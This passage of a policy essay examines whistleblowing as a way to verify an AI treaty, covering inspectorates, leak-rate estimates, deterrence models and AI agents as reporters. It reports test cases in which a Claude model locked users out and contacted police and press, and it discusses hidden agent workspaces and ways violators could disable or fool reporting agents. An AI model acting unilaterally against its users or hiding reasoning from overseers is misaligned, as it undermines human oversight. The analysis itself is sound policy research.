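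California's SB 53 gives public authorities a larger role. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, describes the law's approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, but all of these authorities are domestic.

### Making the officers answer to an inspectorate

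The inspectorate would first have to become the officers' employer, hiring them, paying them from a common fund and deciding where they work. A company could ask for an officer to be replaced but could not dismiss one. The inspectorate would also have to change what the officers check, so that their main task is to compare the company's declaration with the scheduler's records, the power use and the chips in the building. They could mostly do this without reading the company's code.

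Each signatory would then have to write the officers' duties into its own law. *Article X* protects people who choose to report, but officers would need a legal duty to report that overrides confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws. Employees would need written permission to answer the officers' questions, to avoid disputes like the one between OpenAI and Tomek Korbak over his contact with METR.

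Governments would also have to admit foreign officials to their most valuable companies every working day, a much larger concession than an occasional inspection. They could limit the risk by rejecting individual officers in advance and barring the rest from model weights and training code, and they would probably keep military sites closed. The arrangement would have to cover Chinese companies on the same terms, as well as cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the accord.

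A smaller first step would be to keep the auditors the companies already hire and require them to send the inspectorate a copy of any findings about undeclared training. The companies would still pay them, so the inspectorate should recheck a random sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It should also have the right to question any auditor a company replaces.

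## What happens when AI research needs fewer people?

Whistleblowing can expose a covert project only if someone involved might report it. AI systems are taking over more of the work of building AI, so future projects may need fewer people. The best public evidence of how much of this work AI now does comes from Anthropic, which has published several measurements of its own work and in 2026 let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine its internal data.

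### How much of the research AI does in late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Claude, the company's model, was writing 80% of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

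Because more code does not necessarily mean more research, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's September figure for the first measure was 26 percent, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

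METR spent 11 weeks trying to measure AI's effect on progress at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

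People still do the work that is hardest to check automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported fast progress in the skills that AI research requires, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning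 threshold.

AI research may soon depend less on the people who remain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that during 2027 a company would rather keep its AI systems and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but a treaty would slow it. A violator would have to start with the models that existed when the treaty took effect, so the later states sign one, the fewer people a covert project would need.

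### From 300 people to 30

Under Grimes's formula, using the FBI leak rate, a covert project known to 300 people has about a 13% chance of exposure within two years. If AI did most of the work and only 30 people knew, the chance would be about 1.5%. The last column of the table uses a higher leak rate, which assumes that only the 28 agents who did the FBI's hair analysis knew about the scandal.

| People who know | At the PRISM leak rate | At the FBI leak rate | At the FBI rate, counting only 28 agents |
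|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.2% | 13% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 5% | 51% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 8% |

The leak rate is so uncertain that the chance of a 30-person team leaking the secret could be anywhere from almost zero to one in five. But across that whole range, a smaller team is safer for the violator.

No company has shown that 30 people can do the work of 300. If AI had doubled each researcher's productivity, 150 people could do that work, and the chance of exposure would be about 7% at the FBI rate. This estimate is only a rough guide to the present, because METR measured the speed of progress, which also depends on chips, and did not test how many staff Anthropic could do without.

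Officials, executives and data-center staff would still know the project's purpose. In the earlier estimate for a project with a GPT-4-sized team, 85 to 290 of the 100 to 365 people who knew the purpose were researchers or engineers. Cutting that group by nine-tenths would leave about 24 to 104 people who know, most of whom do no research. At the FBI rate, their chance of exposing the project within two years would be about 1% to 5%.

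AI could also speed up the work, leaving less time for a leak. If a team of 30 finished its work in one year instead of two, its chance of exposure would fall from 1.5% to about 0.7%.

The formula also assumes that each of the remaining 30 people is as likely to talk as each of the original 300. A government that needs only 30 can reject anyone it doubts. If each person it kept were a tenth as likely to talk, the chance of anyone talking within two years would be 0.15%. But a small team would probably consist of senior people who understand the whole project, as Pasechnik and Alibek did in the Soviet germ-weapons program, so any evidence they gave would be unusually valuable.

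Even senior people may lose track of what their AI systems are doing. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything their Claude agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their work week, so staff have built tools to summarise the agents' work and monitor it for problems. In the engineer's case, an AI agent might have traced the fault instead, and the engineer would have seen only a message that the cluster was working again.

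Automation also makes compartmentalisation easier, because AI agents could work with the entire codebase while each person saw only one part. However, agents leave extensive written records, including their instructions, code and messages. An administrator with access to these might learn more about the project than any employee could have learned from talking to colleagues.

### The people and chips a project would still need

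Even if AI research is automated, building a data center still takes people to pour concrete, connect the power supply, buy the chips and order the project to begin. Baker and colleagues count all of these people as possible witnesses. In the earlier estimate for a secret site, 310 to 2,300 people would see only part of the project, and at most 50 of them would be researchers or engineers.

This protects a treaty less than one would expect from those numbers, because many of these workers would not recognise a violation, and a violator that uses a declared data center or a single server needs no builders. The argument is strongest for large, undeclared clusters, where it depends on teaching suppliers and contractors what to look for.

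AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A violator that replaced most of its staff with AI would therefore have more hardware to hide, even though it would have fewer people to keep quiet. How much more depends on how efficiently the models run, which nobody outside the companies knows.

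Inspectors could check declared chips for forbidden research done by AI. Scher suggests monitoring AI models' outputs for signs of it and using AI to review the code that companies write. He points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But inspectors would have to confirm that the reviewing AI saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. AI systems are also easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware that inspectors don't know about.

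At a declared company, a smaller staff would at least be easier to interview. If 30 people each visited the inspectorate's secured building for 15 minutes, one interviewer could see all of them in a working day. Weekly visits would be practical, and someone who discovered a violation would wait less than four days on average to report it. However, the company would have fewer people to suspect of making the report.

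Outside evaluators could replace some of the employees who would otherwise have been witnesses. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The redactions in METR's assessment show why a treaty would have to stop companies from deciding what evaluators pass on to the inspectorate.

### Are human sources becoming more valuable?

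Mulligan argues that human sources will remain useful as AI improves. His March 2026 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, is mainly about spies, but much of it applies to whistleblowers. He expects AI to make satellite images and intercepted messages cheap for everyone, but also to make the genuine ones hard to pick out from convincing fakes. For example, a country might generate ten fake phone calls for every real call that mattered. Foreign intelligence could record them all without knowing which to believe, while a person inside the government could point out the real ones.

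The same problem could arise under a treaty. To hide its training run, the engineer's company could have AI write fake customer requests, along with matching complaints, invoices and emails. An administrator who knew that the customers didn't exist would then be more useful to inspectors than additional records.

Mulligan also thinks that some facts will remain available only from people. His examples include facts about leaders' intentions, computers with no network connection, and the off-switches that designers would hide from their AI systems. He adds that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, which could make them more willing to talk to an outsider.

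His argument is about the value of one more source, and he accepts that human sources as a whole become less valuable as fewer people have access to secrets. That is a serious limitation for a treaty, because states want to know how likely they are to hear about a violation at all. Each report could become more valuable even as the whistleblower program became less likely to reveal a violation.

AI also helps a violator watch its staff. Mulligan describes how security services once needed large teams to follow a suspect and could not search most of the recordings they collected. AI can now recognise faces, process audio from hidden microphones and pick out unusual movements without a person watching. Because the data is stored, investigators can check weeks later whom somebody met.

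AI surveillance would be especially effective against a small team. Watching 30 people around the clock, with teams of four working three shifts, would take 360 watchers, any of whom might talk. With AI, a few people could do much of this work. Mulligan notes that no security service can investigate everyone who drops a paper cup in the street, even though a spy may have hidden a message in one. But it can investigate every cup dropped by a known suspect, and it could treat everyone on a secret project with 30 staff as a suspect.

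Inspectors could also use some of this technology. Scher proposes installing monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk researchers. Inspectors would oversee it, and automated analysis would limit how much private information they see. The software might reveal forbidden research at a declared company, but a state would not install it on the computers of a project it was hiding.

### Could the AI systems report violations themselves?

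If AI systems do the work that human witnesses used to do, they will also see much of the evidence. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving AI companies' internal systems reporting channels and training the systems to use them. Agents would report misconduct they came across while writing code, running experiments or monitoring other AI systems, rather than being created specifically to look for it.

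In the essay's main example, an AI agent is improving the software used to train models when it finds that an outside account can access unreleased models. It traces this access to the person who gave it the task, who has also switched off the security alerts. The agent reports this to the company without telling that person.

A treaty version might work like this in the engineer's case:

1. While repairing the cluster, an agent notices a training job on 4,000 chips that the company has declared for customer service.
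2. It checks the declaration and the scheduler's records for an innocent explanation, such as an approved exception.
3. If it finds none, it saves the evidence where inspectors and safety monitors can read it but its user can't.
4. It sends a short report to the inspectorate, with the job's name and dates but no code or model weights.

An AI system would have to report a violation outside the company, because an internal report could warn the violator. The essay leaves open when AI systems should use external channels, since a mistaken report could expose secrets or lead to an unjustified investigation.

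An AI system has no salary, passport or family for a government to threaten. A lab can also run many copies of it at once. If 500 agent sessions each had an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting a hidden training run, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. But copies of the same model have the same training and may all miss the same evidence, so they are much less independent than 500 people.

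### What AI models have done in tests

Some models have already tried to report wrongdoing without being trained to. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that combined evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer and instructions to take initiative. In these tests, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the police and the press. In one, it contacted the US drug regulator about fabricated clinical trial results. The scenarios were artificial, and the instructions were unlike those in normal use.

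Later tests showed that the behaviour is easy to increase or reduce. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several companies in staged cases of misconduct. Some models reported misconduct far more often than others. Telling a model to act morally made reports much more common, while a harder task, more tools or a detailed workflow made them rarer. A covert project would probably give its agents hard tasks and detailed workflows anyway.

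Anthropic treats unauthorised reporting by its models as a fault. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, the company calls it "unintended behavior" and links it to organisations that deliberately conceal serious harm. It recommends against giving such models powerful tools where they might see evidence of this. A company hiding a forbidden training run would fit that description.

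Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude likewise instructs the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. The company accepted that it might be justified in principle, but did not yet trust the model's judgment and thought society had made no arrangements for it. A treaty could authorise AI whistleblowing and make arrangements for it, but wouldn't improve the model's judgment. According to the essay, OpenAI's narrower rules require models to limit and disclose the side effects of their own actions, such as deleted files, but don't cover misconduct by anyone else.

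### False alarms and planted evidence

Even AI agents that rarely make false reports could overwhelm an inspectorate. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and wrongly report one in every 10,000. Inspectors would receive ten false reports a day from that company alone, or about 3,650 a year. They could group reports about the same job and have a different model check them first, but that model might make the same mistakes.

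A particular problem is that AI agents may lack context. An agent might see that somebody had removed three safety tests without knowing that better ones had replaced them. The essay proposes training agents to look for explanations before reporting, which takes time and computing power away from their assigned work. It also suggests testing how often AI systems report the right things, and advises people to act on the reports as little as possible until they know how accurate the reports are.

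People could also deceive the agent. An employee could plant files to get a colleague into trouble, or a rival state could break into a company's network and leave evidence of a violation that never happened. A violator could hide a real violation by showing the agent a forged permit from the inspectorate. Human witnesses can be fooled too, but an administrator can check the server racks in person or ask a colleague, while an agent may have access only to files that the violator controls.

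*AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that, to protect a report, agents may need a private workspace where they can hide some of their reasoning from their users. This creates another danger, because an AI system with harmful aims could use the workspace to plan against its developers. The essay proposes keeping the workspace open to safety monitors, but in a covert project the violator would probably control those monitors too.

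### Why a foreign inspectorate would hesitate to trust it

China would have little reason to believe that an American company's model would report an American violation, because the company could train it to report everyone else's misconduct and ignore the company's own. American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese model. A company might also refuse to let a foreign-built model access its code, for fear that the reporting channel would be used to steal secrets.

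Inspectors can use a report from an AI system without trusting the system. If the report identifies a computing job and its date, they can check those details against the company's records and the electricity supplier's, as they would with an anonymous report from a person. An absence of reports is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing was wrong or that somebody had switched off the system's ability to report.

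A violator might easily disable this reporting system by blocking the agents' connection to the inspectorate, instructing them to ignore the treaty or retraining them. It could also replace them with an openly released model that was never trained to report. Companies have little incentive to install such a system voluntarily, and according to the essay, governments may have to require it.

At declared sites, inspectors could make it harder for a company to remove its agents' tendency to report violations by testing the agents with staged ones. They could also take a cryptographic hash of the approved model and check that the company was still running it. The company would then need to keep a version that reports violations for the inspectors and use a different one for covert work. These checks wouldn't cover a data center that inspectors didn't know about.

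A company would still need people to stop its AI agents from reporting. Someone has to decide to do it, prepare the retraining or the block, and confirm that it worked. If that took five people, then at the FBI leak rate there would be only about a 0.25% chance of any of them exposing the change within two years. But unlike a cooling supplier or an electrician, each of them would know exactly what the company was trying to hide from the inspectorate, and could prove it with a copy of the instructions.

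## How much would the threat of exposure deter concealment?

A whistleblower channel can prevent violations even if nobody ever uses it. Scher and colleagues expect the mere possibility of whistleblowing to discourage states from breaking their draft treaty. A company or government considering a covert project has to weigh what it would gain against the chance that someone exposes it. If the gain is G, the penalty is F and the chance of exposure is p, cheating doesn't pay when:

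p × F > G

Suppose that satellites, chip records and other methods would find a covert project 30% of the time. At the FBI leak rate in Grimes's formula, insiders have a 13% chance of exposing a project within two years if 300 people know about it, and a 65% chance if 3,000 do. If leaks are independent of detection by the other methods, a project with 300 insiders has a 0.70 × 0.87, or about 61%, chance of staying hidden, and therefore a 39% chance of being exposed. With 3,000 insiders, the chance of exposure is about 76%.

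The required penalty also depends on how much of the gain the violator keeps after exposure. If it keeps a share s, the penalty must exceed G × (1/p − 1 + s).

| Total chance of exposure | Penalty needed if the violator loses the whole gain | If it keeps half | If it keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (other methods alone) | 2.3 × the gain | 2.8 × | 3.3 × |
| 39% (with 300 insiders) | 1.6 × | 2.1 × | 2.6 × |
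| 76% (with 3,000 insiders) | 0.3 × | 0.8 × | 1.3 × |

Suppose the engineer's company gains $1 billion from its hidden run and risks a fine of $300 million. If it can keep the model after being exposed, the fine would not deter it even if exposure were certain. If it also has to surrender the model, the combined penalty is enough to deter it once the chance of exposure passes about 77%, slightly more than the best case in the table.

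Insiders would rarely expose a six-week training run before it ended, so the company would mainly fear exposure afterwards. Insider reports therefore deter short violations only if the treaty can still take away most of the gain months or years later.

The two chances may also be correlated. Tight security could both hide a project from satellites and keep its staff quiet, and in the worst case 300 insiders would add nothing to the original 30% chance. Deterrence also depends on how likely the violator thinks exposure is, and nobody knows how likely it actually is.

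### What whistleblower programs have deterred

The best evidence comes from American accounting fraud. The SEC's whistleblower program began in 2011 for all public companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses companies that were already exposed to state whistleblower laws. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts that could cover financial fraud, and a company could fall under one if the state's pension fund owned its shares. These companies already had reason to fear whistleblowers, so the SEC program should have affected them less.

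Compared with that group, companies that faced the threat for the first time became 12% to 22% less likely to commit fraud. The state laws had reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and the effect was larger where whistleblowers could earn more.

Berger and Lee could not observe fraud directly, so they used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is that someone manipulated them. Some companies may therefore have learned to make their accounts look cleaner without committing less fraud. From the middle of their range (a 17% reduction) and an estimate that 11.2% of large public companies commit fraud, they calculate that the program keeps about 1.9% of these companies from doing so. More than 9% would still commit fraud. Berger and Lee did not assess the program's costs.

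*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) examines how companies behaved after an employee accused them. The sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the US Labor Department about retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. These companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies for at least two years after the year of the allegation. This is weaker evidence for a treaty, because a treaty needs to deter companies that nobody has accused yet, and auditors and regulators were probably watching the accused companies more closely.

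Other studies of the SEC program reached similar conclusions. *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2023) compared companies where the program made whistleblowing much more likely with companies where it had little effect. Insiders' profits from buying their own company's shares fell at the more affected companies relative to the others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) covers a study by Wiedman and Zhu that found a similar deterrent effect on aggressive accounting.

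Companies can also avoid the threat of exposure by moving their operations. ScienceBlog reports on a study of a New York law that rewards people who expose tax fraud. Simply passing the law reduced tax avoidance, but companies with only a small presence in New York responded by cutting their operations there. AI companies might likewise move work to a country outside the treaty, although the largest data centers would be hard to move.

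### Would AI companies respond the same way?

Even if the accounting results carried over exactly, most violations would still happen. If 12 companies would otherwise have hidden a training run, a 17% reduction would stop two of them. That might be worthwhile for a regulator trying to reduce fraud overall, but a treaty could fail because of a single hidden run.

AI companies would also have to worry about exposure for less time. In Beri and Baker's sample, wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years in the 19 cases with a known end date. A company planning a six-week training run would face a much shorter period of possible reports before getting the benefit than someone planning a long fraud.

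The evidence probably applies best to violations that leave records. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, analysed SEC cases from 2011 to 2025 that led to sanctions of more than $1 million. About 60% of the $55.8 billion in sanctions came from cases involving poor record-keeping, and only 1.2% from insider trading cases. They suggest that insiders can most easily report what their own company has written down. A run on 4,000 chips leaves scheduler logs and power bills, so it resembles the record-keeping cases more than a small experiment on one server does.

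However, exposure can cost a company much more than the fine. According to the abstract of *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, a 2010 study by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around a public allegation. They fell by 7.3% when managers were accused of manipulating earnings. A 2.8% fall would cut the value of a $100 billion AI company by $2.8 billion, over nine times the $300 million fine. But investors might react differently to a hidden training run, since it could have produced a valuable model.

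Prison sentences for managers could also deter companies that fines alone would not. A company might accept a 39% chance of a fine in exchange for $1 billion, but the manager who gives the order would risk prison for only a small part of that money.

### Why states are harder to deter

While a government's leaders hold power, no court can imprison them for breaking an AI treaty. They may also believe their country's survival depends on having the best AI. The most credible penalty is often that the other side will stop complying too.

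*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this penalty for two rival countries that pause frontier AI development. In its main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, and a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, both resume racing and each gets 1.0. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 3.2 − 2.2p, where p is the chance of discovery, and it falls below the payoff from complying once p exceeds about 32%. The threat to resume racing is believable because a country that discovered the cheating and kept waiting would get only 0.6.

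With these illustrative values, a 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that cares more about controlling AI is harder to deter. In Gan's formulas, doubling the value of that control raises the required chance of discovery from 32% to 50%. The required chance never exceeds 70%, however much a country values control, because a country that complies still expects half of that control.

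Leaders may also misjudge the risk. If the true chance of discovery were 40% but they believed it was 20%, they would cheat. They might expect to dismiss a whistleblower's evidence as a forgery, or count on rivals to stay publicly silent, as Britain and the United States did after Pasechnik defected from the Soviet germ-weapons program.

In Gan's model, discovery helps only if it comes before the cheating country catches up with the leader. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a covert project that starts later catches up faster. The last two columns of the table apply the FBI leak rate to these catch-up times.

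| Length of the pause so far | Time needed to catch up | Chance that one of 300 insiders exposes the project in time | Chance that one of 3,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 7% | 41% |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 5% | 32% |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 3% | 22% |

With 3,000 insiders, the threat of reports could deter cheating by itself at the start, but not after two years. Deterrence would depend mostly on other methods throughout if there were only 300. It is even harder between close rivals. If a country six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months.

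A treaty could also deter states by reducing what they would gain from concealment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would later include other countries. It estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare, and argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That argument holds only while the open projects are advancing, because during a full pause even a slow covert project would eventually overtake them.

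### Did fear of detection restrain nuclear programs?

A high risk of discovery did not stop some governments from building secret nuclear programs. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, the political scientist Vipin Narang calls these countries "hiders" and says that most get caught, giving Libya, Iraq and Syria as examples. Israeli jets bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007. Other countries had less to fear from discovery because a powerful ally protected them. The United States tacitly supported Israel, and China gave North Korea partial support.

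A list of governments that hid weapons programs leaves out those that decided the risk was too high. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) offers some evidence about them. Few countries with nuclear power have built a bomb, even though nuclear power gives them much of the technology they need. The study argues that a civilian program makes a parallel weapons program easier to detect and attracts outside pressure. It also makes sanctions more costly, presumably because the country needs foreign fuel and equipment for its power plants. These two effects are hard to separate, but together they suggest that detection deters governments that have something to lose.

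A country that relies on imported AI chips would be in a similar position, because exposure could cut off its supply. The United States and China have vetoes in the UN Security Council, so they don't need a protector. Exposure would matter to each of them mainly because of how the other responded.

### How fear of reports slows a covert project

Even a government that decides to cheat may work more slowly because it fears its own staff. It might hire fewer people, vet them for longer and stop them from discussing their work. The delay gives satellites and spies more time to find the project. A smaller team may not reduce the risk from insiders either, because it would need to work for longer. At the FBI leak rate, 100 people working for six years are about as likely to expose a secret as 300 people working for two.

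The table assumes that other methods have a 30% chance of finding the project in every two-year period.

| Covert project | Exposure by insiders | Exposure by other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people for 2 years | 13% | 30% | 39% |
| 150 people for 3 years | 10% | 41% | 48% |
| 100 people for 6 years | 14% | 66% | 70% |

In the second row, halving the team makes insider reports less likely but still raises the total. The calculation would favour the violator more if a smaller project were also harder to find, or if AI systems did the missing staff's work without delay.

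Slowing a covert project also helps deter cheating in Gan's model. If secrecy doubled the time the project needed to catch up, monitors could detect violations at half the rate and still deter cheating. Fear of whistleblowers can slow a project even if no insider ever speaks, but nobody has measured by how much.

A theoretical study by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng supports part of this argument. In their model, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, a manager discovers a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. The manager usually shares the information when rewards for whistleblowing are moderate, but keeps it secret when they are very large. The worker then can neither report the defect nor fix it. Zheng compares this to Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled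 information about its faulty machines.

The same behaviour could make a covert AI project more dangerous as well as slower. Engineers who don't know what their colleagues have found may miss signs that a model is unsafe. Managers would probably also exclude the researchers most worried about AI, who might have noticed a problem.

### Harm to honest staff and legal projects

Managers of legal projects might also become secretive if they feared that employees could report any mistake. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting rewards to reports of serious violations, such as undeclared training runs, and letting companies handle ordinary software faults themselves.

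A government might also dismiss or spy on anyone it thought might talk, including people with relatives abroad and public critics of AI companies. Scher warns that verification methods could become tools for political repression and surveillance, but considers whistleblowing one of the least invasive. That is true of the channel itself, but a nervous government could respond to it in very invasive ways. The draft treaty bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but this may not help someone who loses a job before reporting anything. The drafters could extend the ban to dismissals meant to prevent reports. Inspectors could then ask why a company had suddenly replaced many of its staff, although they could not detect a purge at a site they didn't know about.

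Leaked trade secrets could also keep countries from signing the treaty. In Gan's main example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement not worth signing. The model counts only money and other resources, not the harm from leaks. If each country expected to lose as much through leaked secrets as it spent on monitoring, neither would sign. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. Strict limits on what interviewers may ask are therefore necessary for deterrence as well as for companies' profits.

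### If open societies leak more than closed ones

American critics of a treaty could object that it would bind their country more tightly than China. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that AI regulations, particularly those China proposes, would probably harm the United States disproportionately. It says China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing them.

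Whistleblowing could add to this imbalance. Suppose insiders had a 65% chance of exposing an American covert project and a 13% chance of exposing a Chinese one. If other methods found 30% of projects in both countries, the total chance of detection would be 76% for the American project and 39% for the Chinese one. Deterring China would then take a penalty of 2.6 times its gain from concealment, twice the ratio needed to deter the United States.

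If the United States intended to comply, it would lose little from Americans' willingness to talk. Its main problem would be that China could be fairly sure of American compliance while the United States remained unsure of China's. The United States should therefore rely less on whistleblowers in China and insist on more inspections, chip tracking and intelligence gathering. The treaty could apply the same rules to both countries and still let each decide how much weight to give insider reports.

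American openness may make Chinese cheating less likely. If Chinese leaders could see that the United States was complying, they would have less reason to cheat out of fear that it was already cheating. But they might also see a chance to get ahead, so openness would help only if they expected the United States to discover a violation and respond.

The size of the imbalance is uncertain. Americans kept the PRISM surveillance program secret for six years, while Iranian scientists worked with the CIA despite the danger. A protected channel might also make a bigger difference in China, where people can't easily go to the press. But it would have to overcome the fear of much harsher punishments, and no evidence shows that it could.

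### What silence would mean

A treaty could make governments overconfident if they took an absence of reports as proof of compliance. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China has a covert project, and nobody reports one for two years. If insiders had a 65% chance of exposing it in that time, the officials should lower their estimate to 8%, but if the chance was only 13%, they should lower it to 18%. At the much lower PRISM leak rate, with 300 insiders, two years without a report would barely change the estimate.

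An absence of reported violations could mean either that the threat of exposure had deterred them or that they had been concealed. *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* describes nuclear programs that stayed hidden for a long time. If a government stopped looking for violations because it had heard of none, cheating would become safer.

Silence about minor problems could be more informative. Suppose a country's AI workers normally send the inspectorate about five reports a month, mostly about late paperwork or honest mistakes. If they send these independently, the chance of receiving none in a month is less than 1%. A sudden stop would be a reason to check whether managers had intimidated staff or blocked the channel, though the reports might also have stopped because companies were making fewer mistakes.

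Governments can also learn from what a state refuses to accept. Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, found that Cold War intelligence analysts studied which restrictions governments rejected, because the rejections hinted at which nuclear options those governments wanted to keep. A state that refused to let its AI staff meet inspectors in private might have a covert project or might only be protecting military secrets. Either way, other states should treat its staff's silence as weak evidence of compliance.
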